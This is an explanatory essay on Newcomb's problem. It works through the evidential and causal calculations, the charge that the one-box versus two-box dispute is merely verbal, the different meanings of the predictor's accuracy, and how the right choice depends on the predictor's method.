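# Whether Newcomb's problem and similar predictor puzzles are informative or only disputes about words

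## Newcomb's problem and the charge that it is only about words

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how people should choose when they are unsure what will follow. The physicist William Newcomb devised it in 1960 but never published it. His friend Martin Kruskal told the philosopher Robert Nozick about it, and Nozick published it in 1969. A few years later, Martin Gardner introduced it to a wide audience in *Scientific American*. Philosophers have argued about it ever since, and some of them suspect that the dispute is only about words.

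Two boxes stand in front of you. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take and keep the contents of the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or of both boxes (two-boxing). Before you came in, a predictor forecast your choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected you to take both. You know all this, and that the predictor has an excellent record with you and with people like you, but you don't know what it forecast this time. In Nozick's version, the predictor is a friendly being from another planet with an advanced science, and its forecast is "almost certainly" correct.

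| | Opaque box holds $1,000,000 (predictor expected one-boxing) | Opaque box is empty (predictor expected two-boxing) |
|---|---|---|
| You take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick tried the puzzle on friends and students and found that almost everyone thought the answer was obvious. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, quote his report that people split almost evenly over which answer was right, with large numbers "thinking that the opposing half is just being silly". Benford, who had worked with Newcomb, reports that Newcomb himself would take only the opaque box because he saw no reason to fight a God-like being. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, neither choice received a majority.

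Newcomb's problem must be specified carefully because small changes to the story would remove the puzzle. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) lists thirteen conditions. The predictor is part of the physical world and does not see into the future. Nobody can alter the boxes once the predictor has filled them. You then have ample time to think, and you may change any view you held when you walked in. Neal considers this crucial because thinking you did before the prediction might have influenced it. You care only about the money, and each extra dollar is worth as much to you as the last. You play only once. If you played repeatedly against a predictor that learned from each round, one-boxing today could get you a full box tomorrow, and nobody would dispute that it was sensible.

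### The two arguments in numbers

One way to decide is to compare how much money you should expect to leave with given each choice. Let R be the predictor's accuracy, the probability that its prediction is correct given your choice. Assume that R is 0.9 for both one-boxers and two-boxers.

If you take only the opaque box, then with probability 0.9 the predictor foresaw this and the million is there. With probability 0.1 it was wrong and you get nothing:

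0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000.

If you take both, then with probability 0.9 the predictor foresaw that, and you leave with the visible $1,000. With probability 0.1 it was wrong and you leave with everything:

0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $900 + $100,100 = $101,000.

One-boxing has an expected payoff $799,000 higher than two-boxing. This calculation uses evidential decision theory, on which the best act is the one with the highest expected payoff given that you perform it.

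The argument for two-boxing does not use R. By the time you choose, the million is either in the opaque box or not, and your choice will not change that. If it is there, two-boxing pays $1,001,000 and one-boxing pays $1,000,000. If it is not, two-boxing pays $1,000 and one-boxing pays nothing. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in both cases. This is an argument from dominance, the principle that an act is better if it pays more in every state of the world that the act does not influence.

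The clause about influence excludes cases in which the choice affects the outcome. Suppose a student reasons that an evening off is pleasant whether she is going to pass or fail tomorrow's exam, and so decides not to study. Dominance does not apply here, because studying changes her chance of passing. Two-boxers hold that your choice has no such effect on what is in the boxes.

Causal decision theory puts the same reasoning into a calculation. On this theory, the best act is the one with the highest expected payoff, counting only what the act causes. If p is your probability that the million is in the opaque box, one-boxing has an expected payoff of p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing has that plus $1,000. At p = 0.5, the expected payoffs are $500,000 and $501,000. Changing p changes both totals, but the difference is always $1,000.

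The two calculations differ only in the probability they assign to the box being full. The evidential calculation uses 0.9 for one-boxing and 0.1 for two-boxing. The causal calculation uses the same probability, p, for both acts, because the act does not change the contents. Both assume the same payoffs, predictor's record and order of events. So the disagreement does not come from bad arithmetic, and neither side appears to have misread the story.

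How good does the predictor have to be before the two rules part company? Evidential decision theory favors one-boxing when

1,000,000 × R > 1,000 × R + 1,001,000 × (1 − R).

The right-hand side simplifies to 1,001,000 − 1,000,000 × R. Collecting the R terms gives 2,000,000 × R > 1,001,000, or R > 0.5005. At R = 0.5005, both acts have an expected payoff of $500,500. Below that value both theories recommend taking both boxes, and above it they conflict.

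That threshold is barely better than a coin toss, but only because the visible sum is so small compared with the hidden one. In general, the threshold is one half plus the visible sum divided by twice the hidden sum. With $100,000 in the transparent box it would be 0.55, and with $900,000 it would be 0.95. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) uses "a small sum" and "a large sum" instead of dollar figures, which is enough to set up the conflict for a highly accurate predictor.

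The low threshold also means that a predictor that did modestly well from ordinary statistical patterns would be enough, so the puzzle can't be dismissed for needing a god or a perfect machine. Neal builds his case on this, describing setups that he thinks people could run today, though they would be somewhat expensive and ethically awkward.

### Three complaints that are easy to confuse

Neal counts fifty-seven years of debate without a consensus. Such a long disagreement makes people wonder whether something is wrong with the question, and critics have suggested different faults. Some hold that the premises contradict each other, in which case no situation fits the story. Others hold that the story leaves out a fact on which the answer depends, so that several situations fit and call for different choices. Others hold that "what is it rational to do?" has more than one meaning, so that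 even a single fully described situation can have two correct answers, one for each meaning.

Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, argues that the puzzle is contradictory and calls it a "pseudo-problem". He draws on Richard Jeffrey, whose theory the evidential calculation follows. Jeffrey had once thought that Newcomb's problem might undermine the whole Bayesian approach to decisions, but in 2004 he stopped regarding it as a genuine decision problem and compared it to Escher's staircase, on which an unbroken climb brings you back to where you started. Slezak tries to identify the impossible step. He argues that the brain state that matters is the one that constitutes your decision. That state comes after the prediction, so it could have caused the prediction only if causes ran backward in time, which the problem rules out. If the predictor relies on an earlier state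 instead, you might still change your mind after it, so the predictor is reading the wrong state.

To show that Newcomb's problem is incoherent, a critic has to derive a contradiction from its premises as stated. Showing that the situation is strange or rare is not enough. The philosopher Arif Ahmed writes that no real person has faced or ever will face Newcomb's problem, which would make it science fiction but not incoherent. J. L. Mackie went further in 1977 and denied that any conceivable situation satisfies everything one would naturally take the story to specify. One clear description of such a situation would refute him. The bare statistics, at least, can be described consistently: of 200 visitors, 100 take one box and 100 take two, and the predictor is right about 90 in each group.

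Slezak would answer that the conflict lies in the mechanism. But his argument depends on the premise that the predictor must read the decision itself, which is not part of the story. The demon in his own version is right 95 percent of the time, and he does not rule out that it could reach that accuracy by reading earlier signs, with some people still able to surprise it. His case is stronger against a predictor that cannot err, but Wolpert and Benford point out that Nozick asked only for high accuracy.

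A critic who instead makes the missing-fact charge must produce two ways of completing the story, both faithful to the text, that lead to different choices. The critic must also show that people stop disagreeing once they know which completion they are in. Many stories omit facts without causing fifty-seven years of argument, and if one-boxers and two-boxers still disagree about a fully completed version, the omission did not cause their disagreement. The philosopher Isaac Levi made a charge of this kind in 1975, and Wolpert and Benford have made another. Neal replies to Wolpert and Benford that one of their two completions makes the prediction statistically independent of the choice, which removes the predictor's skill and therefore the puzzle. If Neal is right, they have not met even the first requirement, because a completion without a skilled predictor is not faithful to the text.

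*Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2014), a paper in game theory, comes closest to the charge of ambiguity. It describes one-boxers and two-boxers as "both rational", in two different ways. Two-boxers assume that the prediction would have been the same whatever they chose, while one-boxers assume that it would have been different had they chosen differently. A critic who argues this way must identify two separate questions that the word "rational" covers, and show that one-boxing is the right answer to one and two-boxing is the right answer to the other. Most importantly, both sides must accept both answers and find that they no longer disagree, because otherwise the critic has only relabeled their positions.

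Even the people who make these complaints run them together. *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* traces the split to opposite assumptions about how the prediction depends on the choice, which suggests that the story leaves out a fact, yet it concludes that there are two kinds of rationality, as if the trouble were an ambiguous word. An earlier draft of Wolpert and Benford's *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, from 2009, also mixes the two complaints. It concludes that the puzzle presents two incompatible interpretations of a question as one, and that the lesson is that "one must carefully define all one's terms". But on Neal's account, the two interpretations differ in a probability, and supplying it would add information to the story rather than define a term.

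The charges also cannot all be true of the same text. Contradictory premises have no completion, so it makes no sense to ask which completion someone had in mind. Slezak explicitly rejects the view of Levi and the philosopher Phyllis McKay that the choice is obscure or underdescribed, and insists that the story is perfectly clear but still paradoxical.

### How to tell whether a dispute is verbal

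Philosophers often say that a dispute is only about words, usually without testing the claim. Chalmers offers a way to test it in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). Roughly, a dispute is verbal when the two sides agree on the relevant facts and differ only about the language for describing them. More carefully, a dispute over a sentence is verbal when the parties disagree about what some term in it means, and the dispute arises wholly from that disagreement.

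His method is to ban the disputed term and have the parties look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about. Settling that disagreement must also settle at least part of the original one. If they find such a sentence, the dispute was about more than the word; otherwise, it was probably verbal.

The standard illustration of a verbal dispute comes from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel clings to the trunk and keeps moving, so that the trunk is always between them. One camper says that the man goes round the squirrel, and another says that he doesn't. If they stop using the phrase "go round", they have nothing left to dispute. Both agree that the man was first to the north of the squirrel, then to the east, south and west, and that he was not first in front of it, then at its side, then behind it. James could tell them that there was "no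 occasion for any farther dispute". But if one camper believed that the squirrel sat still the whole time, they would still disagree about whether it moved, and somebody would have to look to settle the question.

Applying the test to Newcomb's problem shows that only one of the three complaints, the charge of ambiguity, is strictly a charge that the dispute is verbal. Two people who fill in a missing fact differently may use every word in the same sense but picture different situations. If the premises contradict each other, the story itself is defective, and better definitions will not fix it. A missing fact can also be hidden in a word, since two people may take "accurate" to mean different probabilities. Banning the word then brings the fact into the open, which is a reason to run the test on "accurate", "predict" and "choose" as well as on "rational".

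Two of Chalmers's qualifications matter here. First, a dispute is verbal only between particular people, given what else they agree on, so one pair of philosophers might be talking past each other about the two boxes while another pair, using the same sentences, really disagrees. Second, a dispute can be partly verbal, with some substantive disagreement remaining once the confusion is cleared up.

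The other is an exception to the rule that a dispute was verbal if no further disagreement can be found once the disputed word is banned. If a Kantian and a consequentialist disagree about which acts are right, and "right" is banned, they will restate their disagreement with "ought". If "ought" is banned too, they will soon have no moral vocabulary left to disagree in. Chalmers thinks that they may still disagree, because they may have reached bedrock, a concept so basic that nothing simpler is available for stating what is at issue. He warns that people can appeal to bedrock only rarely, and admits that he has no foolproof way of recognizing when the appeal is legitimate. "Rational" looks like an awkward case, because the question about the boxes is about what you ought to choose. If a one-boxer and a two-boxer can't state any disagreement without the word, they may have been using it differently,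 or they may disagree about an "ought" that neither of them can break down further.

Vermeulen (2018), in *Verbal Disputes and the Varieties of Verbalness*, argues that accounts like this one, which focus on the meaning of the disputed sentence, miss some of the merely verbal disputes that can arise in philosophy. A dispute that passes the test might therefore still be verbal in some other way. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited*, by contrast, puts a heavy burden of proof on anyone who calls a philosophical debate merely verbal, since philosophers tend to choose their words with care and the charge implies that they have been wasting their time. That burden seems fair for Newcomb's problem, because its participants have spent decades defining terms and writing out conditions. A critic should be able to identify the word that still misleads them.

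### What it would take for the puzzle to be informative

Even if the test showed that the dispute was verbal, the puzzle could still have taught people something. Chalmers allows that a verbal dispute can be useful when it leads people to draw a distinction. He also notes that a dispute can be about facts and still be idle. His example is whether the number of odd digits in the first 10^100 digits of pi is odd or even. The answer doesn't depend on language, but nobody has any reason to care about it. Whether the dispute over Newcomb's problem is verbal is therefore a separate question from whether it is informative, and it could be both or neither.

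A thought experiment can reasonably be called informative if it forces people to draw a new distinction, and that distinction matters in cases other than the one that prompted it. James's squirrel fails the second condition, because the two senses of "go round" have no further use once you have separated them. The mathematical concept of a limit, which Chalmers mentions in a note, does much better. Working out exactly what a limit is was useful because continuity and derivatives depend on it.

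Newcomb's problem has a fairly good claim on the first part. According to the *Preface to this edition* (2016) of the reissued book *Rational Decision and Causality*, most philosophers in 1969 knew decision theory in Jeffrey's form, which weights each payoff by your degree of belief in getting it if you perform the act. Nozick framed the problem as a conflict between that formula and dominance. Statisticians had long distinguished correlation from causation, but the problem created new pressure to decide which of the two a rule for rational choice should follow when they favor different acts. Nozick did not fully resolve the question, and he admitted that he had used "influence" and "affect" without explaining them. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright 2008) nonetheless treats the puzzle as a source of lessons about the nature and limits of decision theory.

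The second part is harder to satisfy. José Luis Bermúdez argues that none of the real-life situations proposed as Newcomb problems qualifies. He challenges those who disagree to describe one completely, including how a rational person could come to hold the probabilities it needs. Neal responds with his realistic predictors. These may well show that the conflict between the evidential and causal rules could arise in practice, but someone would still have to build the predictor and its setup for the purpose. Showing that the distinction matters elsewhere requires decisions that people already face, that nobody is predicting, and in which the two rules lead to different choices.

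## What it means to say that the predictor is accurate

Saying that the predictor is 90 percent accurate could mean any of three things. It could refer to the overall success rate, the share of all predictions that are correct. It could refer to accuracy given the choice, the R of the earlier calculations, which means that the predictor is right about 90 percent of the people who take one box and 90 percent of those who take both. Or it could refer to accuracy given the prediction, which means that 90 percent of the people it expects to take one box take one, and 90 percent of those it expects to take both take both.

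All three figures agree if visitors split evenly and the predictor errs equally often in each direction. They differ when most people make the same choice. Suppose 950 of 1,000 visitors take one box, 50 take both, and R is 0.9.

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took one box | 855 | 95 | 950 |
| Took both boxes | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 860 | 140 | 1,000 |

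The rows show how accurate the predictor is for each choice, which is 90 percent for both one-boxers (855 out of 950) and two-boxers (45 out of 50). Its overall success rate is therefore also 90 percent (900 out of 1,000). The columns show how accurate it is for each prediction. It is right 99.4 percent of the time when it expects one-boxing (855 out of 860), but only 32 percent of the time when it expects two-boxing (45 out of 140). Two-boxers are so rare in this group that most of the people it expects to two-box are in fact one-boxers. For the same reason, most positive results on a good test for a rare disease can be false alarms.

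The evidential rule needs the accuracy given the choice, since Jeffrey's theory, as *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* explains, works from the probability of each state given each act. That accuracy need not be the same for both choices. If the predictor is right about one-boxers with probability R₁ and about two-boxers with probability R₂, the evidential rule favors one-boxing when

1,000,000 × R₁ > 1,000 + 1,000,000 × (1 − R₂),

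which simplifies to R₁ + R₂ > 1.001.

This sum is a good measure of the predictor's skill. A predictor that ignores who it is predicting always scores exactly 1. For example, if it forecasts one-boxing for a random 70 percent of visitors, it will correctly predict about 70 percent of the one-boxers and 30 percent of the two-boxers. The evidential rule therefore recommends one-boxing only if the predictor has some skill, but a very small amount is enough.

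### Levi's charge that the answer is indeterminate

By Neal's account, Levi's *Newcomb's many problems* (1978, first published in 1975) took "highly accurate" to mean a high overall success rate. If far more people make one choice than the other, the overall rate can be high even when the success rate for one of the choices, R₁ or R₂, is low. The evidential calculation requires both R₁ and R₂, so Levi concluded that the problem as stated has no determinate solution.

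In the same crowd of 950 one-boxers and 50 two-boxers, a predictor that forecasts one-boxing for everybody is right 95 percent of the time. Every opaque box is then full, so each one-boxer leaves with $1,000,000 and each two-boxer with $1,001,000. Here R₁ is 1 and R₂ is 0, and even the evidential rule favors taking both boxes, by $1,000. A skilled predictor that correctly predicts 95 percent of the one-boxers and 95 percent of the two-boxers has the same overall success rate, but with this predictor the evidential rule favors one-boxing, with an expected payoff of $950,000 against $51,000.

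High accuracy given the prediction would not settle the matter either, although only an extreme case shows this. Suppose 90 percent of the predictor's forecasts of each kind come true, but it forecasts two-boxing for only 10 visitors in every 100,000, so almost every opaque box is full. The million is there for 99.999 percent of one-boxers and 99.91 percent of two-boxers, a difference worth about $890 in expected payoff. That is less than the visible $1,000, so the evidential rule again recommends taking both boxes.

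When the philosopher Robert Stalnaker first heard the puzzle, he imagined a predictor that makes the same forecast for everyone. Neal quotes his recollection that he thought it obvious that one should take both boxes. Since almost everyone would surely do so, he reasoned, the predictor could forecast two-boxing for everybody and be right about 90 percent of the time. Stalnaker adds that he was wrong about how people choose. His imagined predictor would leave every opaque box empty, so one-boxers would get nothing and two-boxers would get $1,000. Anyone who argued with him then while imagining a predictor that could tell people apart would have been discussing a different case.

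Levi has therefore found a gap in the wording, and he supplies the required two completions that call for different choices, at least under the evidential rule. Neal answers that it is natural to require the same high accuracy for people who make either choice, because this measures the predictor's skill however many people choose each way. Nozick's "almost certainly" leaves some room for Levi's reading, but a predictor that uses no information about you fits badly with the rest of the story.

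If people split about evenly between the two choices, as Nozick found, a high overall success rate also implies a high success rate for each choice. A 95 percent overall rate allows 50 errors per 1,000 visitors. Even if every error concerned the 500 two-boxers, the predictor would still be right about 450 of them, or 90 percent. The overall rate leaves the evidential answer open only when the share of visitors who make the more common choice is about as large as that rate.

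The gap makes only the evidential answer indeterminate, because the causal rule recommends both boxes whatever R₁ and R₂ are. Levi's point can explain why a one-boxer and a two-boxer disagree if they picture different predictors, but two sentences are enough to make sure they picture the same one. Neal describes a 1992 experiment in which the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky gave participants the figures that the evidential rule needs. They told 40 participants that 92 percent of the people who chose only the uncertain box had found the large prize in it, against 17 percent of those who chose both. No such predictor existed, and the stakes were only about a dollar. Still, the participants disagreed, with 65 percent taking one box and 35 percent taking both.

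### Wolpert and Benford's two games

In *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, Wolpert and Benford go further than Levi by arguing that the puzzle stays ambiguous even when the predictor's accuracy is definite, because the one-boxer and the two-boxer are playing different games.

They start from the joint distribution of prediction and choice, the four probabilities that correspond to the four inner cells of the table above. You can split each of these into two factors in two ways:

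P(choice and prediction) = P(choice) × P(prediction given choice)

P(choice and prediction) = P(prediction) × P(choice given prediction).

For a random visitor from the table, the probability that the predictor expects one box and the visitor takes one box is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 by the first formula and 0.86 × 0.994 ≈ 0.855 by the second. Both formulas always hold, so choosing between them can't by itself lead anyone to take one box or two. The games differ because Wolpert and Benford add an assumption about who controls each factor.

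In the one-boxer's game, the predictor controls P(prediction given choice). Its method fixes how often it will be right about each kind of person, and you can't alter that. You control P(choice). Let q be the probability with which you take only the opaque box. With R at 0.9, your expected payoff is

q × $900,000 + (1 − q) × $101,000.

This rises with q, so your best play is to make q equal to 1 and take one box for certain.

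In the two-boxer's game, the predictor controls P(prediction), because it has filled the box before you choose. You control P(choice given prediction). You don't know what the predictor forecast, so you can't choose one way if it expected one-boxing and another way if it didn't. You pick a single q, and it applies in both cases. That makes the choice statistically independent of the prediction: learning one would tell you nothing about the other. If p is the probability that the predictor expected one-boxing, your expected payoff is

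p × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000.

You cannot control the first term, and the second is largest when q is 0. So your best play is to take both boxes, whatever p is.

Wolpert and Benford try three ways of combining the two games to see whether Newcomb's problem could be a mixture of them. If you keep your role from the one-boxer's game and the predictor keeps its role from the two-boxer's, the result is the two-boxer's game again. The other two combinations allow you and the predictor to make choices that contradict each other.

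An appendix to *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* gives a short proof that your choice can't be independent of the prediction if the predictor's accuracy is above one half. The proof assumes that the predictor has accuracy R for both choices, and that you take one box with probability q, where q is neither 0 nor 1. The odds that you take one box are then qR to (1 − q)(1 − R) if the predictor expected one-boxing, and q(1 − R) to (1 − q)R if it expected two-boxing. If your choice were independent of the prediction, these odds would be equal, which requires R² = (1 − R)² and so R = 0.5. At R = 0.9 and q = 0.5, for instance, you would take one box 90 percent of the time when the predictor expected one-boxing and 10 percent of the time when it expected two-boxing.

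Wolpert and Benford conclude that Newcomb's question is "not properly posed". They argue that once somebody specifies the game, the question has a single correct answer, and the dominance and expected-payoff principles no longer conflict. Their result holds for any predictor that beats chance, and it does not depend on the order of events. The mathematics would be the same if the predictor made its "prediction" after you had chosen, or even by watching you choose.

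### Correlation without influence

The proof correctly shows that a predictor can't have skill if the choices it predicts vary independently of its predictions. Its implications for Newcomb's problem depend on whether two-boxers have to assume that independence. Neal, who objects that the second game drops the predictor's skill, says they need only the weaker assumption that their choice doesn't influence the prediction.

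A third factor can produce skill without influence. Imagine 500 cautious and 500 bold visitors. Of the cautious ones, 450 take one box and 50 take both. Of the bold ones, 50 take one box and 450 take both. The predictor can see only a visitor's temperament, and it forecasts one-boxing for the cautious and two-boxing for the bold. It is right about 450 of the 500 one-boxers and 450 of the 500 two-boxers, so R is 0.9 for both choices. Every cautious visitor had a full box and every bold visitor an empty one, whatever they chose. The prediction and the choice usually match because temperament is their common cause, although neither causes the other.

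Wolpert and Benford's model has only two variables, the prediction and the choice, so it leaves out temperament. Including temperament allows a single model to contain the facts that matter to each side. The one-boxer can point out that 90 percent of one-boxers became millionaires, compared with 10 percent of two-boxers. The two-boxer can point out that, within each temperament, people who took both boxes left with $1,000 more than those who took one. Both statements are true of the same 1,000 people, so the two sides need not be playing different games.

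The causal calculation doesn't depend on your choice being statistically independent of the box's contents either, even though it uses a single probability, p, that the box is full. Suppose R is 0.9 and you think you are equally likely to take one box or two. Your probability that the box is full is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. You can hold that probability and still believe it would rise to 0.9 if you learned that you had taken one box. Neal cites the philosopher David Lewis, who insisted that causal decision theory must use the unconditional probability even when the conditional one differs.

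Readers had made a similar objection to the two-boxer long before Wolpert and Benford. Scientific American (1974) reported that many who wrote in about the puzzle thought the dominance argument assumed probabilistic independence. It also asked what you should do if you knew that other people could see into the opaque box from the far side. They would already know whether the million was there when you chose, and the predictor's record could be just as good.

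Wolpert and Benford's model does not distinguish between a predictor that fills the box before you choose and one that fills it afterward, so it leaves out the fact on which two-boxers rely. If the predictor fills the box after watching you choose, your choice causes the million to be there, and both the causal and evidential rules recommend one-boxing. If it fills the box beforehand, the causal rule recommends taking both boxes. In a footnote, Wolpert and Benford acknowledge that in conventional game theory the one-boxer's game would require you to choose before the predictor does, which the story rules out. So if their two games are read as accounts of who influences whom, the first has the wrong order of events and the second has a predictor without skill.

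Still, the two games show where the disagreement lies. When one-boxers compare the two acts, they hold the predictor's accuracy fixed and let the probability of a full box change with the act. Two-boxers hold the contents of the box fixed, so the prediction turns out right for one act and wrong for the other. The two sides agree on the situation and disagree about how to compare the acts, so their disagreement doesn't mean that the description of the situation is incomplete.

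### Accuracy for a crowd and accuracy for you

The temperament example also shows why an accuracy figure that is right for a population can be wrong for you. Suppose you know that you are cautious and that the predictor goes by temperament. The prediction will be right if you take one box and wrong if you take both, so the 90 percent figure no longer matters. The million is certain to be in the box whatever you choose, so both rules tell you to take both boxes.

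To exclude such cases, Neal puts a condition on what you know. While you deliberate, nothing you know should change your probability that the prediction is correct, given either choice. In symbols, if B stands for everything you know,

P(correct given one-boxing and B) = P(correct given two-boxing and B) = R.

This condition is demanding because B includes everything you know about your own history and state of mind. Neal's examples include living in Paris, having hated your decision theory course, having a headache, and noticing that you are inclined to take one box but want to think some more. If any of these gives you reason to expect the predictor to do better or worse with you than with other people, your R differs from the population's.

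If a predictor is right 90 percent of the time, it is easy to believe that you are among the 10 percent it gets wrong. You might have an argument for two-boxing that seems clever and unusual, and suspect that a predictor relying on your age and education could not have anticipated it. It is much harder to believe that you are among the 0.01 percent whom a 99.99 percent accurate predictor gets wrong.

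Neal calculates how much the predictor's accuracy for you, given what you know about yourself, can differ from its accuracy for the whole population. In his examples, the predictor sorts people into two groups and has an overall accuracy of 0.7. If nothing you know distinguishes your group from the other, its accuracy for you is also 0.7. But if you know you have a trait that the predictor ignores and that only a fifth of people share, its accuracy for you can fall to 0.56 for either choice, because a predictor can reach 0.7 overall while doing badly with so small a minority.

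Your opinion of your own group can make the accuracy you should expect from the predictor depend on your choice. In another example, your group makes up a fifth of the population, and you start out thinking that it is more given to one-boxing than the rest. You should then expect the predictor to be right with probability 0.769 if you take one box, but only 0.287 if you take both. The million is therefore probably there whatever you do, with probability 0.769 if you take one box and 0.713 if you take both. The evidential rule still favors one-boxing, but by only $55,000, compared with $399,000 for someone to whom the 0.7 applies.

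Levi's problem can arise even within a single person's beliefs. Neal imagines that half of the visitors use a random device to take one box with probability 0.8, and the other half do so with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell the two groups apart and predicts the likelier choice for each, so across the population it is right about 80% of one-boxers and 80% of two-boxers. If you are in the first group, you know that it predicted one-boxing. Your overall probability that it is right about you is still 0.8, but you are certain that it is right if you take one box and wrong if you take both. The evidential rule therefore gives you no reason to favor one-boxing.

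Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, analyzes a player who believes that the predictor knows everything the player knows and more, and that it reasons correctly from its data by Bayes' rule. Whether one-boxing is best still depends on what the player believes about the predictor's additional data, which may not include the information that would distinguish the player from someone who chooses the other way.

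*The philosopher's paradox* (Viger, Hoefer and Viger, 2019) illustrates the case for one-boxing with a story that runs into this problem. On a game show, an oracle called Cassandra has interviewed two contestants and filled the boxes. The host announces that her predictions are correct 99 percent of the time. One contestant, a single parent of three, takes one box and wins $1,000,000. The other is a graduate student in philosophy, which is all Cassandra asked her about, and her classmates scoff at the parent for passing up the extra $1,000. The student reasons that she can't change what is in the opaque box, so she takes both boxes, finds the opaque one empty, and leaves with $1,000, muttering that otherwise she would have had nothing.

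Neal points out that she is right, although the story seems meant to make her look foolish. She knows that Cassandra had only one fact to go on, and she knows from her classmates' scorn that philosophy students overwhelmingly take both boxes. She can therefore work out before she chooses that the opaque box is empty, as if she could see inside it. Most defenders of either rule would take both boxes in that situation. Cassandra has been right about 99 percent of contestants overall, but this contestant should think it almost certain that the prediction will be correct if she takes both boxes and wrong if she takes one.

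Neal tries to fix the story. Suppose the student has only just started her degree, has never heard what her classmates think, and doesn't hear them scoff. If she considers herself a typical philosophy student, her own choice is evidence of what such students do, and so of what Cassandra predicted. But Neal also makes her a former military intelligence officer. If she thinks this sets her apart from other philosophy students, she again has no reason to apply the 99 percent figure to herself. Cassandra could predict 99 percent of philosophy students correctly without being able to predict the few who used to work in intelligence.

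Viger and colleagues switch between two kinds of accuracy. The host gives an overall success rate, but their analysis treats it as the fact that 99 percent of the people who choose one box receive the million. Their argument for one-boxing doesn't depend on the game show, however. They accept that two-boxing would be rational if the past successes were lucky guesses, but they assume that the predictor succeeds by using signs of how each player reaches a decision. This assumption is closer to what the puzzle requires. Cassandra's single question doesn't satisfy it, because the answer reveals which group the student belongs to and very little about how she in particular will reason.

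### Does the disagreement survive?

The parties can apply Chalmers's test to the word "accurate" by describing the predictor without it. They can say that 90 percent of the people who take one box find the million, compared with 10 percent of those who take both, and that nothing you know about yourself makes those figures less applicable to you. They can also say that the predictor set the contents of the box before you began to deliberate, and that nothing you do now will change them.

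Some disagreements end there. Someone who pictured Stalnaker's predictor, which makes the same forecast for everyone, will see that this is a different case. So will those who took both boxes because they thought they were too unusual for the predictor to read, and there may be many of them. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the accuracy were only 0.6, though Neal thinks he was wrong. But anyone who takes one box at 0.99 and both at 0.6 is not following either rule as it stands, since the evidential rule still favors one-boxing by $199,000 at 0.6. Perhaps such people doubt that a figure as low as 0.6 applies to them. If so, they have changed their minds about the facts of their own case, not about how to choose.

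Other disagreements remain even when both sides describe the predictor in nearly the same way, as Neal and Ahmed do. Both use 90 percent as an example. Ahmed, who defends the evidential rule, also holds that someone facing Newcomb's problem has no evidence that sets them apart from everyone else who faces it, which is close to Neal's condition. They can agree on every number in the calculation and on what those numbers describe, yet under Ahmed's rule one should take one box, while Neal recommends taking two.

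This counts against Wolpert and Benford's claim that the question has a single correct answer once the game is specified. A two-boxer will accept the accuracy from the one-boxer's game and still take both boxes. The two-boxer disputes a claim that doesn't use the word "accurate", namely that the difference between 90 percent and 10 percent is a reason to leave the $1,000 behind, even though leaving it will not put anything in the other box.

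## How the answer depends on the way the predictor works

The two-boxer argues that leaving the $1,000 behind will not put anything in the other box. Whether that is true depends on how the predictor gets its results, and Nozick describes the predictor's record in much more detail than its method. In *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*, Mackie (1977) went through the possible methods and asked what causes what in each. He called the predictor "the seer" and cut the large prize to $10,000.

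| Method | What causes what | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Trapdoor: the prize starts in the box and drops out if you go for both | Your choice causes the contents | One box |
| Backward causation | Your choice causes the earlier prediction, which causes the contents | One box |
| Repeated play: the seer learns from each round | Your choice in this round causes the prediction in the next | One box |
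| Hypnosis | The seer fills the box or leaves it empty, then makes you choose to match | Both boxes, if you can break free |
| Reading of character | Your character causes both the prediction and the choice | Both boxes, if you can still act out of character |
| Luck | Nothing connects the prediction with the choice | Both boxes |

If the predictor cheats by using a trapdoor to change the opaque box's contents after the choice, one-boxers and two-boxers would both take only that box and leave the $1,000. Leslie (1991) thinks backward causation would also remove the paradox completely, provided people knew that taking one box caused the earlier prediction and that the prediction then determined the box's contents as usual.

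Nozick declined to consider influence backward in time, but some people take it seriously. A columnist in the New Statesman (2025) had assumed that causes must come before their effects, but reconsidered after talking to the Australian philosopher Huw Price. The columnist reports that our best understanding of quantum mechanics requires, or at least allows, backward causation, and that this would dissolve the paradox. But even if some quantum events do affect earlier ones, it does not follow that reaching for a box affects a forecast that somebody made yesterday from an interview. The usual story gives no reason to expect this particular choice to influence this particular prediction.

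When the seer reads character, the advice depends on whether the reading has happened yet. Before it, you may still be able to turn yourself into someone who takes one box, which would cause the seer to fill that box. Afterward, you gain by acting out of character and taking both. Mackie thought the best character would be one that fools the seer: you would appear to be a one-boxer, perhaps intend to be one, and then change your mind at the last minute. In repeated games, you would have to convince the seer each time that you had reformed, and then take both boxes again. If many players could do this, though, the seer would soon lose its record of accuracy.

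The choices in the table are those that causal decision theory recommends. Evidential decision theory recommends the same choices for the trapdoor, backward causation and repeated play. It also does so for luck, because a run of coincidences gives you no reason to expect this prediction to be right. The two theories recommend different choices only when the predictor is a hypnotist whose subjects sometimes break free or a reader of character who sometimes errs. If nine people in ten obey the hypnotist, someone who ends up taking one box has good evidence that it is full, even though the choice did not cause it to be full.

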